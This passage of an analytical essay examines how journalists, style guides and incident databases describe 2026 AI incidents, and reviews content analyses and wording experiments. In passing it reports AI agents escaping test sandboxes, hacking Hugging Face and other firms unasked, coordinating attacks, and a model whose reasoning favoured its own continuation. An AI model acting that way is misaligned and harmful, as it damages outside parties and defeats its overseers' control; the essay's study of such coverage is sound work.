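Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have gone furthest in proposing replacements. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they sort humanising language into categories, such as words for thinking, emotion, communication and agency. They argue that phrases which give agency to a machine often hide people's interests and goals, and they suggest making people the subject or choosing a less active verb.

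| Usual wording | Bender and Inie's replacement |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They admit that some of these rewrites are clunky, and they invite better ideas for the last one. The main difficulty, though, is that the rewrites imply intent. "The students used ChatGPT" is an improvement because the students meant to use it and knew what for. The same rewrite turns the Hugging Face story into "OpenAI used software to break into Hugging Face", which most people would read as an accusation that OpenAI planned the attack.

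Replacing "goal" with "success condition" also makes misalignment harder to describe. A success condition is what the designers decide to reward. In a case like the game-playing agent that ignored the coin, a writer needs a second term for what the agent's behaviour was directed at. "Goal" may be a poor word for that, but Bender and Inie's list has no other word for it.

Removing agency from the description can also lead people to dismiss the event. In July Platformer reported hearing the argument that because agents have no agency, there was nothing to worry about. That doesn't follow, and careful critics of "rogue" don't believe it. Seth conceded that OpenAI's agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". But people can easily go from "the software has no intentions" to "this was an ordinary software fault", which understates what happened.

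### Talking as if machines had minds

People who replied to AP objected for different and partly incompatible reasons. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," Shevlin wrote. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that AIs literally do "*clearly* think and understand", and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems able to solve famous mathematical problems by themselves.

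Rozenshtein has a point, since AP could have given all of its practical advice without taking a position on whether AI systems think. Some eminent scientists also reject AP's position. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton telling an audience about a chatbot that "really doesn't want to be shut down", and Hinton meant it literally. Ball's argument depends on defining thinking by its results. That definition is defensible, but it covers only two of AP's four verbs, because solving a mathematical problem is no evidence that a system feels anything.

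Shevlin's argument is the strongest of the three, although the film review is a weak example. Filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is invented, but readers of a news story about AI may not know whether the reporter means "wanted" literally, since experts like Hinton sometimes do. Goedecke (2026) makes a better comparison in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. People write that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has feelings, because the word helps predict what Amazon will do.

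These replies came from people whose employers could benefit if the public blamed models instead of companies. That is a reason for caution, but employment is a poor guide to what people think. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) describes an earlier round of the dispute, which began when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as three successive "civilizations". Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to stop using loaded words such as "suicide" for what the agents did, while Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", which makes people think of AI systems as more passive and stupid than they are. At OpenAI, Altman called the technology a tool, while a researcher known as Roon preferred to describe it in human terms. Hurley found more agreement at Anthropic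 than elsewhere.

Both sides claim that their way of talking explains the agents better. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Seth compares agents following their code to water flowing downhill. The economist Christian Catalini blames training, in which developers had repeatedly rewarded models for solving this kind of problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, found it "extremely hard" to describe the incident without human terms. Goedecke argues that people who think of agents as broadly human-like could have expected them to cooperate, divide up work and quarrel, whereas people who think of them as mere programs need a new theory for each behavior.

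Seth's comparison is true of all software, so it can't distinguish an agent that follows its instructions from one that doesn't. OpenAI's own findings about training support Catalini's explanation. Goedecke's explanation is weaker than it sounds because humans sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse. Human-likeness therefore fits both the agents that joined the attack and the few that declined, and couldn't have been used to predict which agents would join.

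Each side has one clear success in the record of the summer's incidents. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, described the attack on Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how the agents' work would be graded. Salvaggio objected that this treats the model as an independent actor. But Coxon's account is close to what Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts, and it was better than OpenAI's first explanation.

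Describing AI in human terms can make it sound too innocent, although the usual complaint is that it makes AI sound too frightening. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents, which it later withdrew, relied largely on what its models supposedly believed. The word "believed" made the models sound more innocent than they were.

The most useful position in the dispute comes from one of the critics, Salvaggio (2026), whose *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* borrows two ideas from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, and taking the *design stance* means predicting it from what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio often uses the intentional stance and finds "what is the model trying to do" a useful question, as long as people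 then ask where the trying came from. Salvaggio objects to people in the industry who stop at the first question, which lets them avoid discussing their own decisions, but also rejects the opposite extreme, because software that runs code has acted on the world whether or not it intended anything.

### Mind, direction and accountability

Much of the dispute comes from treating three independent questions as one: whether a system has a mind, whether anyone directed what it did, and who is accountable for it.

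Suppose a guard dog bites a visitor on its owner's command. The dog has a mind of some kind, somebody directed the bite, and the owner is accountable. If the owner used a remote-controlled machine to do the same damage, the only difference would be that the machine has no mind. If the dog bit without a command because the owner left the gate open, nobody would have directed the bite, but the owner would still be accountable. If the dog got out because a vandal broke a properly locked gate, the bite would also be undirected, but the vandal would be accountable.

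AP's statement is only about minds, so it could be correct even though nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI would still be accountable for running the test and missing the warning signs, even if Ball is right that the agents understood what they were doing. Critics who want companies held to account therefore don't need to win the argument about minds, and they weaken their case by relying on it.

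The word "autonomous" encourages the confusion. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) that it leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy, and that talk about AI hides the people involved at every stage of design and use. To an engineer, an autonomous system works without step-by-step control. The people who build these systems are autonomous in a much fuller sense, because they decide what to build, how to test it and when to stop, and others can demand reasons from them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind arguments about existential risk from AI, similarly urges more attention to how society uses AI and less to the worst imaginable outcome.

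*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) argues that a model itself could never be accountable. Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and co-author Nobel Suhendra think that people become responsible for a plan when they can step back and question it, whereas language models only extend a plot that somebody else began. They argue that what looks like a model going rogue is a failure to notice that the plan has stopped making sense, which they consider a serious risk.

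This fits Mythos 5, whose reasoning favoured whatever let it continue. It fits less well the Anthropic research model that concluded its target was real and stopped, or the OpenAI agents that refused to join the attack. Even if a future model could question its plans as well as a person can, nobody has worked out what holding it to account would involve, since it would have no money to pay damages and no career to lose.

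Deciding which people are accountable can already be hard. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, uses the term "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers, business clients and users can each point to someone else. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the model and run the test, so it had no one else to blame. Accountability was less simple to assign in Anthropic's hacking tests because its partner Irregular was also involved.

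### One headline, three ways

A story can drop the word "rogue" and still leave out the company. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* avoids the word, and its summary uses the accurate phrase "unauthorized actions", but models are still the only actors. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also carries a headline with "rogue" in quotation marks. The marks show that somebody doubts the word, but not which part of it.

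The Washington Post's headline named OpenAI only as the owner of the models. A writer could replace it in at least three ways:

| Subject | Headline |
| --- | --- |
| The agents | OpenAI's AI agents hacked a company that nobody had told them to attack |
| The company | OpenAI failed to contain a hacking test that hit another company |
| Both | OpenAI failed to contain its AI agents, and they hacked another company unasked |

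With the agents as its subject, the headline keeps the most newsworthy fact, that no person directed the attack, without claiming anything about what the agents wanted. Its weakness is that OpenAI appears only as a possessive, so a reader could think the company was merely unlucky.

The headline with the company as its subject makes clear who is accountable for the test. But it leaves out the agents, and it would be equally true if an employee had typed the wrong address. Someone who read only this headline would think the event was an operational lapse, so it understates what happened even though every word is accurate.

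Naming both the lapse by people and the unsanctioned action by the agents is the best of the three, and OpenAI had disclosed enough on 21 July to support both. It makes the headline five words longer than the Post's, which matters on a phone screen. It also leaves out the models' training, so readers could easily conclude that better containment would solve the whole problem. No headline that day could have done much better, because the evidence about training came out in August.

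The wording would need checking before being used for other incidents. In the UK institute's tests, staff had given the agents internet access on purpose, so the accurate phrase would be "failed to monitor", not "failed to contain". In the Mythos sandbox test, "unasked" would describe the model's posting of details online but not its escape, which it had been asked to attempt.

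## What counts of news stories and incident databases show

Examples show that conflation and understatement happen, but not how common they are. The misleading headlines about Mythos and Hugging Face could be typical of the coverage, or they could be the few that critics noticed and shared. Finding out would take a *content analysis*, in which researchers define a set of texts, decide what to look for, and count how often it appears.

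Several groups have counted news stories about AI, but no published study seems to count those that conflate operational lapses with loss of control. The articles they counted appeared before 2025, so the counts don't cover reporting on the leaks, withheld models and intrusions of 2026. They are still useful as a baseline, and anyone counting conflation would face the same difficulties in sorting stories into categories.

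### How much of the news was about losing control

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o model identified the articles that described an effect of AI, then summarised and categorised each negative effect. Of the 16,312 articles with negative effects, 50.6% reported risks to society, such as job losses or deception in elections, 32.9% reported legal risks or risks to people's rights, and only 7.24% reported existential risks.

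The existential category combined loss of control, misalignment and the end of humanity, so loss of control alone was probably even rarer. The percentage also excludes articles that mentioned no negative effects. Existential risks appeared in just under 3% of all the articles the researchers downloaded.

These figures are rough. Two people who coded 1,060 of the summaries agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs much less closely, with an average F1 score of 0.60 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant summaries. They left out system and operational risks, where a story about a misconfigured test would most naturally fit, so the study can't compare coverage of operational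 lapses with coverage of loss of control.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, analysed 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period, using seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, averaging 0.90. Depending on the country, 31.1% to 38.6% of articles that described negative effects covered malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because it was worried about this kind of misuse. Reporters had been writing about misuse for years, so it's hard to argue that some of them blamed the sandbox escape for the decision because misuse was unfamiliar to them.

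A category for "AI system safety, failures and limitations" was less common, reaching 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. It covers different worries. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak products, such as a chatbot that relies on "crude guardrails", while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or cause "loss of control over human civilization". The researchers gave these as examples and didn't count them. But if the category had grown in July 2026, nobody could have told from the total whether journalists were writing more about faulty software or about catastrophe.

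Privacy and security had a separate category, and GPT-4o could assign each effect to only one category. An article could report several effects, so the data might show how often security problems and AI failures appeared in the same article. The researchers didn't report that figure, and it wouldn't show whether a journalist had claimed that one caused the other.

Both studies also relied on articles that were free to read. In the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls.

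### Cautious newspapers and anxious headlines

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found little hype about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, although complaints about sensational AI stories often assume that the press has always hyped AI. Three graduate students coded 208 articles. Most contained neither grand promises nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than grand promises. AI's shortcomings came up in 53% of the articles, but only 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or compared AI to a runaway train, and just a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

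The study appeared in 2026, but the articles it examined date from July 2021 to June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the news about AI then concerned its limitations. The study is therefore not evidence that elite newspapers covered the incidents of 2026 with caution.

Its more useful finding is that 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with a stake. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since a story about a new product will naturally quote its makers. Still, a similar count of the 2026 coverage could test whether stories that cited only the company were more likely to repeat its explanation, since most of the early information about the intrusions came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If they were, understatement could have spread without any journalist intending it.

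The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the first months of ChatGPT. It too found more critical coverage than people had assumed, along with a recurring idea that AI's advance was inevitable.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), an earlier study from the University of Málaga, came closer to measuring language that suggests AI is slipping out of control. It built an "AI anxiety index" and applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, published before and after ChatGPT's launch. The index combines several measurements into a score for how far a headline presents AI as alien, meaning autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. It measures tone rather than accuracy. For example, "OpenAI's AI agents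 hacked a company that nobody had told them to attack" presents the agents as highly autonomous, and it is true.

### Testing amplification on Korean news

In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) applied the amplification framework to 56,468 Korean news articles from January 2023 to June 2024 and 68,393 of the most-liked reader comments on them. Software grouped sentences and comments with similar meanings into topics. The largest topics in the articles were about business, including cloud services and semiconductors, while the largest topic in the comments was short selling (betting that a share price will fall).

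Kim and Jung then scored how closely the wording of each topic matched the definitions of 22 risks. In the news, the closest match was cybersecurity (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558). In the comments, the closest match was misuse (0.507), and cybersecurity was not in the top five. They concluded that the media had limited power to amplify risks, because readers did not always take up the topics that the news emphasised.

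This is some evidence against the idea that the public absorbs whatever journalists stress. But the score measures how similar two texts are, not how worried people are, and Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification. People who comment on news sites are also an unusual group, and they were responding to articles that journalists had already selected.

The risk nearest to loss of control was "governance", which ranked fourth in the news and third in the comments. Its definition included problems with human control over AI behaviour, but also data fragmentation, so little can be inferred about control from the ranking. One reader wrote that ChatGPT reminded them of the film *Terminator* and imagined machines keeping humans as servants, but that comment was grouped under a topic about cryptocurrency losses.

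### Comparing AI with other news

A count of AI stories means little unless we know what else was in the news. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) point out that most researchers studying media amplification search for a single topic, such as "zika" or "swine flu". This can make an event look more important than it was, especially if the search also picks up articles that aren't about risk. They instead searched for general words such as "harm" and "uncertainty", and found 271,854 American articles from 2000 to 2021. They sorted these into seven categories, including technology, and identified 14 events that stood out from the usual level of risk news in their category.

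They also found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. An AI company that left files publicly accessible during a war or a pandemic might therefore get little attention, whatever the files contained. A test of whether a dramatic event makes later lapses more newsworthy has to account for this. A researcher who searched only for "rogue AI" would certainly find a surge in July 2026, but would not know whether it was large compared with coverage of an ordinary cyberattack, or whether a later fall was due only to other news.

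In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) focused more on how people think about AI than on how often they mention a risk. They used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three continuing debates over how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something with a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. The dispute over the AP Stylebook therefore continued an older debate. They also found that people struggled to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

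The study was designed to build a theory, not to measure how common each view was. But it suggests that a coding scheme for the 2026 incidents should record whom a story holds responsible separately from whether it gives the AI human traits.

### One intrusion, twelve entries

Incident databases seem to offer a quicker way to get numbers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which builds its entries from news. In mid-July 2026 the OECD listed about 16,358 of them. It calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if one plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software creates an entry:

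1. A news service groups articles that report the same happening.
2. Language models classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, first from a summary and then from each article. The most common answer among the articles decides.
3. A language model writes a title and summary from three articles by different outlets, favouring highly ranked ones.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

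The software adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This description dates from 2025, and the OECD may have changed the models since.

News about the Hugging Face intrusion continued for more than two months, and at least twelve entries cover it, alone or with other cases. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) came first, before anyone had publicly identified the agent as OpenAI's. A later entry, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, added a victim, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) added that the agents had been communicating for months. Comparing summaries is meant to catch duplicates, but this became harder because each new disclosure made the next summary less similar to the last.

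The entries also differ on basic facts. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its role. The explanation attached to *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the intrusion as disruption of critical infrastructure, while most of the others classify it as harm to property. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* identifies the system as ChatGPT.

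Only two of the twelve titles contain the word "rogue", but "escape" appears in the title or summary of every entry except the first. "Escape" is a fair word for what OpenAI's agents did, since they got out of their sandbox, but it can still confuse people. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports that agents escaped, then that none left OpenAI's network. Both can be true if the models kept running on OpenAI's computers while reaching other companies' systems over the internet, but the summary doesn't explain this.

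The word "escape" is more misleading when an entry covers several companies. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) are conflations because both include Anthropic's models among those that escaped, when people had left the models' internet connection open. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is also a conflation because it attributes the wiki posts and the Hugging Face attack to the same agents, though the researchers who found the posts thought the two groups of agents were probably separate.

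The worst example is *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026). Persistent Mode was an experimental feature that let OpenAI's programming assistant work for days without supervision. The intrusion came from a hacking test, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators blamed Persistent Mode. Despite its title, the entry includes an explanation that "no harm or incident has occurred" and classifies the event as a hazard. The software seems to have mixed up an article about a new product with background about the intrusion.

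Some stories also understate the problem. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), from July, attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration, as Anthropic mostly did at the time. But *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, still gives misconfigured tests as the only cause, at about the time Anthropic also reported two alignment problems.

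Journalists may not be responsible for all of this, because a language model wrote the titles and summaries. It could have copied an error from an article or introduced one. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not check the accuracy of the news it uses. A count of the word "rogue" in these titles would therefore reflect the language model's word choices at least as much as a newspaper's.

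### What the duplicates do to a count

The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, lists the intrusion as a single event. Its entry, *Incident 1604*, collects 12 reports under one neutral title, and its notes run from early July to late September. Five of the reports have "rogue" in their headlines, but the editors didn't use the word in their own title or description. The intrusion therefore counts once in this database and at least 12 times in the other.

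Dividing the OECD's total by a fixed number wouldn't correct this, because the repetition depends on how long a story stays in the news. A single entry can also cover several intrusions. Anthropic's July disclosure covered intrusions into three organisations, and the OECD's July entry combines them. Counting entries therefore makes one attack by OpenAI's agents look much bigger than three by Anthropic's models. A chart of entries by month would rise most steeply after the most heavily covered events, even if the number of intrusions stayed the same.

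The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares the shares of coverage that 14 themes receive. Comparing shares helps when the total amount of AI news is growing, but a theme's share can still rise because the software has entered the same cyberattack in the database many times.

One decision can also produce duplicates. At least four entries from April record Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) combines that decision with the leak of Claude Code's source code. The summary avoids a false link by saying the two happened "separately", but the entry still counts them as one hazard. Its explanation for that label mentions only Mythos, so anyone counting hazards would miss the leak. The title is also wrong, because the code belonged to a programming tool, not a model.

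The other three are *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026), which misspells the model's name. The last of these and *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) are both dated 19 April, two days before Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access. A researcher therefore couldn't safely use these dates to compare coverage before and after the news broke. The software may have added later articles to an event it had already registered.

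All four April entries, however, correctly attribute the restriction to fears about misuse or cybersecurity, and none of their summaries mentions the sandbox escape. Because the software favours prominent outlets, this is weak evidence that much of the mainstream coverage gave Anthropic's actual reason and that The Next Web's headline was not typical.

### How to count conflation

A proper study would need to start from the stories. Suppose researchers collect 200 stories about AI companies (all the numbers here are invented). They mark which of the four kinds of event each story mentions: an operational lapse, release restraint, an unsanctioned model action or loss of control. Sixty stories mention two or more. The researchers then take every link those 60 stories draw between events, check it against the record, and find that 24 of the stories assert a link the record doesn't support.

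Of the 60 stories that covered several kinds of event together, 40% conflated them. The rate is 12% across all 200 stories about AI companies, which is how often someone reading such stories would come across the error. A press release announcing that "40% of AI stories mislead readers" would therefore be wrong.

If ten of the 24 stories are the same news agency report printed in ten newspapers, journalists made the error only 15 times. Removing the nine extra copies lowers the rates to 29% (15 of 51) and 8% (15 of 191), assuming the sample contains no other copies. Researchers should remove copies when studying how journalists work but keep them when studying what readers saw.

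Deciding whether the record supports a link takes judgement, so a second person should code the same 60 stories without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose that each of them marks 24 stories, but they disagree about six:

| | Second coder: unsupported link | Second coder: no unsupported link | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: unsupported link | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| First coder: no unsupported link | 3 | 33 | 36 |
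| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

They agree on 54 of the 60 stories, or 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each coder marked 40% of the stories at random, they would both say yes 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say no 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.79

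A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.79 is good. Vicsek and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and generally scored above 0.80.

Kappa also depends on which stories the researchers include. If they added the other 140 stories and counted both coders as saying no to all of them, kappa would rise to about 0.86 even though the coders' judgments had not improved. The researchers should therefore calculate kappa only on the stories where the coders had a real decision to make.

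High agreement doesn't show that the coders are right, either. Two coders who believed that Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the escape would agree perfectly about The Next Web's headline, and both would be wrong. Coders need a written record of each event, with dates, since companies such as Anthropic later changed their explanations. They could judge each story first against what was public on the day, which is the only fair test of the journalist, and then against what emerged later.

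The search for links would also miss most understatement. A story that reports an intrusion only as a misconfigured server mentions one kind of event, so it would be among the 140 stories that the coders never checked. The coders would have to check those stories for omissions too. If they found 20 that left out a model's unsanctioned action when it was already public, understatement would be nearly as common as conflation.

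## What experiments on wording show

To find out whether misleading stories change what readers believe, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then compare the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, chance is unlikely to explain a clear difference in their answers.

No published experiment seems to have tested how wording affects readers of news about an AI company's leak, withheld model or runaway test. Researchers have tested related questions, including how headlines about catastrophe affect readers and whether people blame a company less when a text describes its AI as the one acting.

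### Headlines about catastrophe

A common complaint is that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

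The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small but fairly solid. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

The same headlines had mixed effects on how people rated immediate harms:

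| What people rated | First result | Result in the third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

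Only the fall of 0.42 supports the complaint about distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on humanising AI, accepts this as evidence that individual readers aren't distracted. It adds that talk of catastrophe could still divert regulators' attention or research funding, which a survey of readers can't detect.

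If these results apply to coverage of leaks, a story that ties a leak to loss of control might make readers slightly more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about ordinary security. But the control group read nothing, so the experiments can't show how the effects of such a story compare with those of an accurate one.

### Agent or tool

Critics of the word "rogue" expect readers to blame a company less when its AI appears to act alone. The oldest relevant experiment gives them only partial support. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500, and much of the publicity credited it to an AI, although a Paris art collective had produced it with an algorithm developed by others. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people an account of how such art is made that described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist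 in its own right.

About 320 people took part, judging by the test statistics. Those who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible, but held both the AI and the technologist who had created the algorithm more responsible. Each shift was modest, about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The shifts were larger, about 0.5 to 0.6, when people divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the humans.

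The wording therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both built and used the AI, so it's hard to say whether its share of the blame would rise or fall. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their AI artist acted more independently and sounded more human, and either difference could have caused the result.

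Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a text much closer to a news report. They told 122 students in South Carolina about a chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose dangerous cold remedy put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot was the subject of most of the sentences. The other version began with the company and presented the chatbot as its tool. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

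On average, students gave the company 72 when the chatbot was the agent and 69 when it was the instrument. They gave the chatbot 50 and 49, respectively. On these averages, the wording seems to have hardly mattered, and the small difference for the company goes against the critics' prediction.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless concluded that the agent wording made students hold the company less responsible. They argued that averages were a poor guide because many students had answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, so they used a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI. In this model, wording had a significant effect on the company's rating (p = 0.036). The agent wording also raised the chatbot's rating, but only among students with little experience of AI.

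This evidence is weak, partly because the model's estimates conflict with the reported result. The estimated effect of the wording and the estimated change in that effect with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should shrink or reverse as experience rises. But Petersen and Almor report that it held for everyone and was stronger among experienced students. The two texts also differed in more than grammar, because only the agent version stated that the chatbot "made an error". A larger study would need to find the same effect before anyone used this one to argue that "rogue" headlines protect companies.

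### Two studies that found little effect

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, studied trust instead of blame. The group included Emily Bender, a critic of humanising language, and so might have welcomed evidence against it. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust more. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in human terms and the other in plain terms.

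When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the humanised description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. A gap that small could easily be chance. The result was almost the same when they judged which product would work better for its users. But people preferred the humanised wording for recommender systems and personal assistants, and in the first of the two rounds they preferred the plain wording for drones. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

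The most relevant null result comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which asked participants directly about responsibility and loss of control. Between January and May 2026, Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human terms, which said that nobody understands "how they think", while the other half's version said "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and this comparison includes the 718 who passed a reading test.

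Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can distinguish "no effect" from "not enough data". With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who was responsible for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI could match human teachers, was inconclusive.

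The evidence is weaker for language models alone, the kind of system behind the incidents of 2026. Results for seven of the 13 outcomes, including the developer's responsibility, favoured no effect, but those for loss of control and the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive. The texts were also neutral explanations of the technology that described no failures. Human wording may matter more in a story about a break-in, where readers are looking for someone to blame.

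A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views of AI's effect on society became much more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also had less faith in safety testing, although the questions on testing differed before and after, which could explain part of the change. Even these articles produced no clear change in beliefs about loss of control, and the evidence favoured little or no change in how responsible people held developers.

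Hou and colleagues concluded that a text's claims may matter more than whether it uses human terms. This is reasonable, but the warning articles differed from the others in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which claims changed people's minds.

### Who gave the order

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed the facts of a story instead of its style. In all their scenarios somebody lost money because of a bank hack that involved a user and an AI system. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

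| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power, and chose hacking as a way to get money | 49 | 73 |

These differences are far larger than any that researchers have found from human wording. They also matter for news coverage, because a reporter who leaves out an instruction, as many did with the Mythos sandbox test, changes the facts as readers see them. Carro and Lagnado did not test news stories, but their results suggest that this omission could mislead readers more than a word like "rogue".

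People placed no more blame on an AI that sought power on its own than on one that chose a criminal way to do its job. Safety researchers consider this distinction important, but readers may not give it much weight, at least when deciding whom to blame.

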